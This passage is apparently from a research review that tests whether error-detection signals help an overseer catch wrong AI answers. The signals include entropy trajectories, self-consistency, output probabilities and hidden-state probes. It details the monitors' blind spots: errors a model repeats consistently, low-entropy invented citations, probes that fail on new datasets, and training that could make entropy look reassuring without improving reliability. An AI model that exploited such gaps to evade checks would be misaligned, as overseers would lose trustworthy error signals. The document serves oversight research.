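In an exploratory analysis, Cochran compared the shape and the total drop with a simpler signal, the entropy after the last step. The table lists the AUROCs, with low final entropy taken to predict a correct answer.

| Model and benchmark | Monotone or not | Number of rises | Final entropy | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
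| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 | 0.517 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.668 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| R1-Distill, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

Final entropy ranked answers better than the yes/no monotonicity flag in all eight settings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the flag, which has only two values. On MATH-500, just 14.6% of Qwen's chains were monotone, and the flag cannot rank the remaining 85% among themselves. Its AUROC was therefore only 0.569, despite an accuracy gap of 27.5 points between monotone and other chains. The number of times entropy rose is a fairer comparison, and final entropy ranked answers better than that count in seven settings.

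On MATH-500, the total drop in uncertainty also ranked answers better than the number of rises did for all four models. An overseer who discarded the total drop because of the pilot would have lost the better signal.

The drop depends on where a chain starts as well as where it ends, which may explain why it works on one benchmark and not the other. Consider three chains:

| Question | First entropy | Final entropy | Total drop | Answer |
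|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Hard, resolved | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | Right |
| Hard, unresolved | 1.609 | 1.055 | 0.554 | Wrong |

Final entropy separates the wrong answer from the two right ones. The total drop ranks the wrong answer between the right ones, because there was no uncertainty to remove on the easy question. Without that question, the two signals would give the same ranking. GSM8K probably has many questions that are easy for these models from the start, while MATH-500 has fewer. Comparing the starting entropies on the two benchmarks would test this explanation. Cochran instead noticed that the correlation tended to be larger in settings where the chains had more measured points.

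### Truncated chains and uncertain steps

Cochran limited each chain to 600 tokens, which cut off 36.0% of Qwen's chains on MATH-500. This could create a false correlation between the total drop in entropy and correctness. A chain cut off halfway tends to have high final entropy and so a small drop, and long chains tend to come from hard questions that the model gets wrong.

To test this, Cochran reran Qwen on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which reduced truncation to 3.2%. The correlation moved further from zero (interval 0.423 to 0.568), so truncation is not a good explanation for Qwen. Truncation may matter more for R1-Distill, which answered only 34.0% of GSM8K correctly, far below its usual level, because its token limit cut off many chains before they reached an answer. Its AUROC of 0.812 for final entropy, the highest in the table, could partly come from detecting unfinished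 chains, which an overseer can see without sampling.

Zhao used a limit of 512 tokens and did not report a truncation rate. In Cochran's setup, that limit cut off 45.0% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, recommends reporting the truncation rate for each dataset, because a pooled rate can hide datasets where the limit matters.

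Another problem was how the program separated steps. Cochran's prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the program split chains only at blank lines. Mistral often wrote its steps without blank lines between them, so the program counted the whole chain as one step. This excluded 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K problems, compared with 1.7% of Qwen's. In a sample of 100 problems for each model, splitting at every new line would have raised the median number of steps from 2 to 8 for Mistral on GSM8K and from 7 to 25 for Qwen on MATH-500. Uncertainty has fewer chances to rise in a chain with fewer measured points, so whether a chain counts as monotone depends partly on its layout.

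The last measured point also means different things for different chains. If a chain has already stated its answer, the model usually adds nothing when asked to continue, and the program uses the previous point instead. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, this happened in 65 of Qwen's 67 finished chains and in none of the 33 truncated ones. The effect on the results is unknown and hard to guess. If the model did continue after stating its answer, it would probably repeat the answer, so final entropy would be near zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

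Zhao also varied the tolerance for a rise and found that every value from 0 to 0.10 gave the same 21.9-point gap. This is weak evidence of robustness because, as Cochran showed, the result is nearly guaranteed. With at most five answers, entropy can take only 13 values, and no two are closer than 0.0152. Changing the tolerance from 0 to 0.01 therefore can't reclassify any chain, and only 1.9% of rises were 0.10 or smaller.

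### A correctness label made from the signal's own samples

A more serious weakness of the comparison between final entropy and shape is that the correctness label was not independent of final entropy. Cochran calculated final entropy using five continuations from the last measured point, and graded the majority answer among the same five.

Suppose a chain correctly concludes that the answer is 12, but the five continuations give 12, 15, 9, 20 and 7. The entropy is 1.609, the highest possible. The five answers are tied, so the program has to pick one, and four of them are wrong. If it picks a wrong one, final entropy appears to have detected an error, although the chain was right.

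Cochran had kept the full text for 100 of Qwen's MATH-500 problems and could therefore grade the chain's own answer instead. The two labels agreed on 85% of the problems. With the new label, the AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the yes/no flag stayed at 0.541 and the number of rises at 0.660. Final entropy's lead over the number of rises shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which is too small to trust on 100 problems, but its lead over the yes/no flag is still substantial.

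The total drop's correlation with correctness was less affected, falling from 0.350 to 0.315 on the same problems, so the shared samples explain little of that correlation. The original study's label may have had the same flaw, because Zhao did not state exactly which answer counted.

Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of whether X-rays and CT scans reveal a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the same scans before deciding. This makes the scans look more accurate than they are.

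Random errors in the labels do less harm than errors related to the signal being tested. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors unrelated to the signal only add noise, which can pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but does not favour any one signal. Errors related to the signal shift its AUROC systematically, and collecting more data does not help. For example, word-overlap labels favour short answers, and so do several signals, which makes those signals look better than they are.

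### Other kinds of entropy, and training to lower it

Several studies track the model's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, instead of its uncertainty about the final answer. *ERR+* (2026) averaged this entropy over many reasoning chains and found that it fell more sharply in correct ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* used features such as the slope of the uncertainty curve and reached an AUROC of up to 0.807. However, *InfoDensity* (2026) reported that changes at single steps are too noisy to identify wrong steps, and that entropy also fell in wrong chains in three models.

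We can't tell from these results whether a drop in answer entropy is informative, because entropy across several answers behaves differently from entropy within one answer. Althoubi compared the two in eight models. Entropy over the final answers of eight separate chains had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879, depending on the model. Entropy over the tokens of a single answer had an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for one model.

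Cochran warns that developers could train a model to produce smoothly falling answer entropy without making the model more reliable. *ETR* (2026) already uses similar training, rewarding models for steadily reducing next-token entropy to shorten their reasoning while keeping it correct. Falling entropy may be a weaker sign of correctness in a model trained this way, so an overseer would have to test the signal again.

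### Replicating a failure

A signal that fails in one study can still work elsewhere, and a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that it failed even in that study. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that the study may only have had too few data. To show that a correlation is negligible, researchers should decide in advance which values are too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. With 300 problems, the interval around Zhao's correlation of −0.059 runs from about −0.17 to 0.05, so it extends outside a range of −0.10 to 0.10. Cochran's interval for Qwen on the full GSM8K set lies within that range, so the reproduction is better evidence for the null result than the original study was, but only for that model and dataset.

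Repeating a null result without this check proves little. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 null results from a large project that repeated cancer experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successful replications because neither the original result nor the new one was significant. Only four passed when both confidence intervals had to lie within a preset range, even though the range was generous.

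Zhao reported that, among reasoning chains whose entropy rose at least once, the size of the largest rise was unrelated to correctness. Cochran replicated this result in most settings, with correlations between −0.144 and 0.028.

A mistake in the analysis can also make a signal seem to fail when it hasn't. Cochran tested a filter that combined the number of rises with the agreement among the last five continuations. For the comparison, the filter was supposed to keep as many answers as the yes/no flag, but many answers had tied scores and the program kept all of them. On GSM8K it kept 87% of Qwen's answers instead of 59%, and the filter showed no clear benefit in any setting. Once the numbers matched, the filter lowered the share of wrong answers among those kept by 1.4 points for Qwen on GSM8K and 15.5 points on MATH-500. Using the same five continuations for the filter and the correctness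 label may have inflated these gains too.

In the reproduction, Cochran ran each of the eight settings only once and skipped a planned check with three random seeds. Cochran also sampled the chains at a temperature of 0.7 instead of Zhao's 0.1, which made them more random. Chains at the two temperatures had nearly the same lengths and truncation rates, but their entropies may differ, so Cochran recommends running Qwen again at 0.1.

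## Do repeated agreement and trained probes pass the same tests?

The entropy after the last reasoning step ranked answers better than the shape of the entropy's fall did, and it measures how much repeated samples disagree. Researchers often recommend agreement between samples, output probabilities and probes trained on hidden states in place of attention maps, heatmaps and stated confidence. All three have done well in some of the earlier cases, but they too have to catch the errors that matter, beat simpler signals and keep working on new data.

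### Errors that a model repeats

Self-consistency catches an error when the model's answer changes from one sample to the next. If a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability $q$, the chance that ten independent samples all give it is $q^{10}$. When $q = 0.4$, that chance is about 1 in 10,000, so disagreement will almost certainly reveal the problem. When $q = 0.99$, it is about 90%. Taking more samples doesn't help, because they only measure $q$ more precisely, and a high $q$ shows only that the model tends to give that answer, whether or not it is true.

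In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the answer a model gives without randomness with 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same, and unstable otherwise. They counted both kinds in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

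The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets, when the wrong answers were all of one kind.

| Signal | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Output probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
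| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Every such error has the lowest possible entropy, and a right answer can match that entropy but not go below it, which limits the AUROC to 0.5. If 80% of the right answers are unanimous too, the AUROC is 0.40. Details of the entropy calculation could explain the few values slightly above 0.5. Unanimous answers also tend to have high output probabilities, so the second row isn't very surprising either. The probes' results are more informative, because the definition doesn't involve hidden states. Their AUROC fell by between 0.064 and 0.135 on the same dataset, and they still found many of these errors.

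A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which the first model repeats across samples. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answers to another and combined probes on both models. This raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, and to 0.836 with a smaller Qwen model.

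### An eye chart read consistently and wrongly

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, July 2026) tested commercial models on the eye charts that opticians use for people who can't read Roman letters. Each chart shows the letter E 61 times in shrinking sizes, and the reader says which way each E points. On four of the charts, all the Es point the same way. The researchers counted a model's reading of these charts as consistent if it gave the same direction for every E on the chart. The table shows the models' results in their default "Fast" mode.

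| Model | Consistent readings | Correct directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% |

An overseer who checked only consistency would have approved all four. The gap for Gemini is wider than the table shows, because its 43.0% includes charts with mixed directions, which don't count towards consistency. On charts where all the Es point the same way, Gemini read at least 88.1% correctly when they pointed right, 11.0% when they pointed left, 1.4% when they pointed down and none when they pointed up. The average is 25% to 28%, hardly better than a program that always writes "right".

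This kind of consistency is easier to achieve than agreement between separate samples, since a model writing a list of 61 directions can simply continue as it began. But the study also contains a repeated error in the usual sense. Claude in Fast mode gave the same overall direction for each of these charts whichever operator ran the test and whichever of two prompts they used, and it read none of the upward Es correctly. It mostly called them downward. Through the programming interface, a Claude model had read the same chart perfectly, so a test there would have missed the problem. (The researchers did not always record the exact model version, which may account for part of the difference.)

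Wasif and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the majority answer across all models and modes. How often a model agreed with the majority had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy. But this correlation covers only eight combinations of model and mode, and it shows which models are more accurate, not which of a model's answers are wrong. Each model's own answers also counted towards the majority, and models that share a bias would agree on wrong answers. The researchers point out that the method worked here because the majority was usually right.

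### Output probabilities and invented citations

Output confidence has given mixed results so far. On chest X-rays, the margin predicted whether the model was right better than the heatmaps did, but on yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, output confidence was barely better than chance.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions. Half had known answers. The other half, such as those about fictional diseases or future events, had none, so the models should have declined to answer. The entropy of the models' next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning it tended to be higher when the models made something up.

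The paper then simulated an overseer who can check only some answers. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. The column for random checks is calculated for comparison and assumes that checking a wrong answer always fixes it.

| Share checked | At random | By length | By entropy | By entropy, with a lookup for citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
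| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Using entropy to choose which 30% of the answers to check finds about 60% of the errors. But length, which needs no extra computation, provides a good part of the same improvement over random checks. As with the pooled chest X-ray findings, part of entropy's success may come from separating unanswerable questions from ordinary ones.

When the models gave citations, entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones, the opposite of what an error signal should show. Mason and Anand's explanation is that a plausible reference in a standard format is easy to write, whereas a real one requires specific details that the model may recall with less certainty. An overseer who checked the highest-entropy answers first would therefore start with the real references. The paper gives no separate AUROC for citations, so the strength of this reversal is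 unknown. Mason and Anand's remedy is to look up whether the cited source exists.

The paper argues that entropy is harder to fake than text because it comes from the same computation that chooses the words. That may be so, but the citations show that a model can write falsehoods with low entropy without special training. Refusals are another problem, since "I don't know" can have an entropy as low as a well-known fact. This matters to someone who wants to use entropy to learn which questions the model can answer, but hardly to someone who only wants to catch false answers.

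### Do probes add anything?

The model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state, so a probe has access to at least as much information as those probabilities contain, but using that information is harder. For an unusually strict comparison, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (*Confidence Without Cause*, November 2026) wrote 155 sets of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one set, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost two thirds lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

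The researchers called a set sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, and tried to predict which sets were sensitive. This label doesn't measure correctness, as the example shows, so the study is only indirect evidence about spotting errors. On 135 sets, a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier trained on the model's next-token entropy and 0.651 for one that used only the words of the problem.

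To compare the probe with entropy, the team resampled the 135 sets 10,000 times and scored both predictors on the same sets each time. The probe led by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it could be somewhat worse than entropy or a good deal better. The probe's score of 0.760 is also the best result from 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for choosing the best layer. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the stable sets, entropy missed fewer of the sensitive ones. The probe led the word classifier by 0.11, so comparing it with that classifier alone could have made it look successful.

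Output confidence sometimes predicts correctness better than a probe trained to do so. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions in seven models. The probe was slightly better in the two smallest models, and output confidence was better in the other five, by 0.023 to 0.101 AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for output confidence and 0.671 for the probe. (The paper's abstract gives a largest gap of 0.157, which doesn't match its table.) The researchers reported each probe's best layer and word position, which favours the probe, but they trained each probe on only about 400 questions, very few for hidden states with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Unlike output confidence, a probe can flag a question before the model writes anything. At that point, the probe's AUROC for Qwen was 0.630.

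Probes did better in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). The researchers showed four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters medical exam questions, each with an answer that was wrong half the time. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions from the same exam. Across four writing styles, they beat self-consistency over three samples by 0.06 to 0.11 and token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31. But asking the model whether the answer was correct, and reading the probability of "yes", worked about as well in the two larger models. Because the researchers supplied the answers, the probes learned to recognise false answers, which may differ from predicting the model's own errors.

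The choice of measure can also change how the signals rank. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the best Brier score, but after rescaling, the output-based signals generally had lower calibration error.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn patterns specific to a dataset instead of anything about truth. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained the text of both a right and a wrong answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. HalluSAE's 0.93 also comes from HaluEval, so the same shortcut may have raised it.

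Probes still did well on one of the two datasets with freely written answers. On HaluBench, a simple probe from 2023 had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over 12 models. Wording may have contributed to this as well, since the table lists 0.77 for the wording comparison on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes it as at chance there. On the other dataset, RAGTruth, the same probe scored 0.46. (The paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table includes one at 0.78.)

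Probes transferred poorly between the datasets. A probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.804 on new HaluBench examples but between 0.481 and 0.595 on the other five datasets. Two smaller experiments had similar results. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, and neither its new probe nor an ordinary linear one transferred robustly. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a direction derived from matched pairs of examples separated those examples with an AUROC of 0.943, but its AUROC on model-generated answers was 0.477.

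Datasets differ in many ways at once, so such failures don't show what a probe is sensitive to. The medical study changed one thing at a time. The table shows how much the average AUROC fell from its value on the original exam questions or, for specialties, on those used in training.

| What changed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, such as clinical notes or casual language | 0.10 |
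| Source of the questions: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source of the questions: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of these questions in the format of the original exam barely changed the AUROC (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto suspect that the low scores come from how the examiners devised the wrong answers. The probes did better on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, with AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680 in the two larger models. Even when the probes still ranked answers well, the best threshold varied with the writing style, from 0.04 to 1.00 in one model, so an overseer couldn't have kept a fixed cut-off.

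A probe that works on one kind of statement can also get another kind backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements, where they were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would be expected if they had learned whether the things named in a sentence belong together, since Paris and France do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

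Models may still have a general representation of truth despite these failures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on them, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the statements, and the probes transferred substantially better. In one test, the training statements said that one number was larger than another, and the test statements said that one was smaller. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong. The probe was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion, which is an improvement but still too inaccurate to be useful to an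 overseer.

Training on varied data looks like the best remedy so far, but it requires labels for every kind of question the probe will be used on. Even then, the labels may be misleading. *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges that its training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so a good score can't show whether its probes detect unsupported claims or just reproduce the annotators' judgments.

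### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Usama and Chang found that models hardly used the information that their probes read. Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training in *Lagged Coupling*. After 1,000 training steps, probes could already read the target of some simple tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' answers took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the full training run.

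Xun then tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to change the output. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers worse in four and better in one. Chance would produce about two exceptions, so these five are weak evidence of an effect. The tasks were narrow and the intervention changed only one layer, so stronger methods might have a larger effect.

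Other attempts at steering also failed or worked only partly. Roy and colleagues tried six steering strengths in each of their seven models and corrected no wrong answers. In the physics study, switching off four attention heads removed the sensitivity to irrelevant details in 20 sets of problems, so those heads affected the behaviour. But adding the probe's direction to stable problems made only 37% of them sensitive.

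These results are a serious obstacle to correcting a model through the direction a probe reads. They matter much less for detection, which only requires the reading to correlate with correctness. A barometer can help predict rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Still, if the model doesn't use the information that a probe reads, the correlation may break more easily when the questions change or developers retrain the model. This could be part of why probes transfer poorly, but none of these studies tested it.

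### Costs and blind spots

| Signal | What it requires | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability or entropy | Access to the model's probabilities | Errors the model writes fluently, such as invented citations |
| Self-consistency | Several extra runs, often ten | Errors the model repeats |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One extra run | Errors the model also accepts on a second look |
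| Probe | Access to hidden states, and labelled answers for training | Errors unlike those in the training data |
| Comparison with a second model | At least one run of the other model | Errors the two models share |
| Looking up a cited source | A search for each citation | Real sources that don't support the claim |

Except for repeated sampling, the methods differ less than one might expect in the computation they need to run. Mason and Anand put the overhead of exporting entropy at about 2.4%. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, the simple probe took about a tenth of a second per answer once the hidden states were available, and their own took 1.2 seconds. Most of the effort in building a probe goes into collecting labels, and some of the work must be repeated for every new model. *Grounding Probes* estimates that extracting the hidden states again takes under an hour per model on one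 A100 graphics processor, plus a search for the best layer if the model's design is unfamiliar.

Some of these blind spots overlap. Self-consistency and output confidence tend to miss the same repeated errors, so combining them adds little protection.

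## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The figures in this table come from different models and questions, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that signal is better than those in other rows.

| Signal | Intuition | Test | Main result | Strongest exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp attention on an image | Focus means the model found the evidence | Mann and colleagues correlated sharpness with correctness | Correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 | Classifiers trained on attention in text models: AUROC up to 0.945 |
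| Heatmap over the chest | Right place, so right finding | Chapagai and colleagues added it to confidence at new hospitals | AUROC never rose by more than 0.011 | Missed findings, with weights refitted on local labels: up to +0.052 |
| Strong activation | A strong response means strong evidence | Hein and colleagues analysed inputs far from the training data | Near certainty about meaningless input | Selected neurons, within one subject area: average AUROC 0.783 |
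| Stated confidence | A model that states 95% has grounds for it | Cacioli asked a small model 1,000 trivia questions | AUROC 0.554 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one set of tests: AUROC 0.851 |
| Total fall in uncertainty | Good reasoning narrows the answers down | Zhao and Cochran correlated it with correctness | −0.059 and −0.018 on grade-school problems | Same model on competition problems: 0.414 |
| Repeated agreement | Guesses vary and knowledge doesn't | Wasif and colleagues showed models eye charts | Gemini: 96% consistent, 43.0% correct | Entropy over eight separate answers: average AUROC 0.828 to 0.879 |
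| Output confidence | Right answers should get high probabilities | Mann and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about photographs | AUROC 0.532 to 0.554 | PaliGemma on general questions about photographs: AUROC 0.892 |
| Probe on hidden states | The model contains more information than its answer shows | Hussain and Kantarcioglu moved a probe to other datasets | AUROC 0.804 at home, 0.481 to 0.595 elsewhere | A probe trained on several kinds of truth did well on every dataset tested |

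### Why the signals failed

Several signals measure something other than correctness. Attention shows where in a picture the model retrieved features from, but, as Mann and colleagues point out, not whether it interpreted them correctly. A heatmap shows where the evidence for a finding lay, but the evidence behind a false alarm usually lies in the chest too. Agreement between answers measures how strongly a model tends towards one of them, which may be wrong. On the eye charts, a single direction accounted for 53% to 80% of the wrong readings in every combination of model and mode, and errors that regular can look as consistent as correct readings.

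Other signals hardly vary. Cacioli's model stated near-maximum confidence on 977 of 1,000 questions and got 572 right. If those 977 replies had all given the same number, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.527, even if the other 23 answers had all been wrong. The measured AUROC was 0.554, so the near-maximum replies must have differed slightly. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about small models in general, but adds that such a model may give a usable signal when asked for its confidence in another way.

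A signal can also duplicate the information in simpler signals. For example, the total of DenseNet's heatmap duplicates the classifier's score. The heatmap's position also partly duplicated the margin, but only for negative decisions, where their rank correlation was −0.36 to −0.50.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) directly measured how much a probe repeats information available without access to hidden states. Their baseline combined almost all of that information: the prompt, the answer's text and length, the token probabilities, the agreement between samples and the stated confidence. They then added the probe. One task was to recall the catalogue codes of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The probe did well on its own, but adding it to the baseline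 raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, and Llama's gain fell to 0.0387 when the baseline also included the full text of the reply.

The tiny gains on the first task are limited evidence about hidden states. For Qwen, the code alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, which left little room for any other signal to improve the result. The same codes could occur in the training and test data, so a detector could partly learn which codes were fake.

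The same confidence score can mean different things depending on the task or the type of token. The small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee audited were far more overconfident on hard exam questions than on easier tasks, so interpreting a stated 90% from one of them requires knowing the task. Token probabilities have a similar problem within a single answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that numerals, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words in all five models they tested, so an answer with many numerals can score higher without being more likely to be right.

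### Why the intuitions lasted

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used saliency maps and single neurons as case studies to argue that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples. An example is persuasive partly because the reader already knows whether the answer was right and can see a reason for it in the picture. Zhao illustrated the shape signal with one chain whose entropy fell smoothly and ended in a right answer, and another whose entropy rose midway and ended in a wrong one. Both patterns occur, but most wrong answers in the pilot came from chains whose entropy never rose.

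Striking failures have the same weakness. PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog but missed its collar, which shows that sharp attention doesn't always mean a right answer. But one example can't show whether sharp attention usually goes with right answers, and it took 3,090 labelled answers to show that the tendency was weak at best.

High accuracy can also make a useless signal look good. Qwen2-VL correctly answered 87.4% of the questions about objects in photographs, and its attention measures had an AUROC of 0.501. Someone who checked only the answers with sharp attention would have found roughly 87% of them right, which would seem to confirm that the signal works. The answers with diffuse attention were right about as often, but few people have a reason to check those.

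Checking both groups requires labels showing whether the model was right, and these are often hard to get. A heatmap takes moments to draw, but five radiologists had to agree on the labels for the X-rays from Hanoi. Without labels, researchers and developers tend to test other things, such as whether a map matches the region a person would have chosen, changes when they randomize the network's weights, or appeals to users. The chest X-ray heatmaps passed the randomization test and still failed to flag false findings.

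### How pooling creates and hides a relation

Even with good labels, a test can mislead if it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and 20 of 100 hard ones.

Signal A is random within each task, but always higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Signal B is perfect within each task, since every right answer scores above every wrong one, but all its values are higher on the hard questions. (An activation that also grows with the length of the question could behave like this.)

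| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | In the right order, signal A | In the right order, signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,000 | 3,600 |

Signal A has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, although it can't separate right from wrong answers in either task. Signal B separates them perfectly within each task, but its pooled AUROC is 0.36, so a researcher who saw only that number might discard the signal or use it in reverse. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links this problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a relation within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

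Pooling can hide information even when the tasks are equally hard. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each group but whose values depend mostly on the group. With two groups of equal size and equal accuracy, its pooled AUROC is 0.75. The researchers also compared 35 uncertainty measures on 11,019 answers from one language model to questions from four tasks. In 66 comparisons on the held-out half of the data, one measure beat another within every task but lost to it under some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers adjusted each measure to have the same distribution of values in every task.

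Real signals can closely resemble signal A. Bulut found that a score based only on a problem's difficulty, without the model's solution, had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A reconstruction of a published probe, which reads hidden states after the first four tokens, reached 0.849 on pooled problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Many tests include only one attempt per problem, so their AUROC is calculated entirely from pairs of attempts at different problems. A high AUROC on these tests can't show whether the probe detects failing attempts or just hard problems.

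Recognising hard problems is still useful for deciding where to spend tokens. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* simulated agents with a fixed token budget. Allocating the budget by task difficulty worked better than only stopping runs that seemed to be failing. Stopping runs early became worthwhile once the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

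Zhou and colleagues found that token certainty separated easy from hard questions better than it separated right from wrong answers to one question. This held for every model and measure they tried, but the size of the difference varied. In GPT-OSS-20B, token certainty was near chance at separating right from wrong answers to one question, whereas in one of the Gemma models it did fairly well on both comparisons. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a different result from Bulut's for hidden states. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Both results can be correct, because the researchers used different models and read the hidden states at different points.

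### Four kinds of failure

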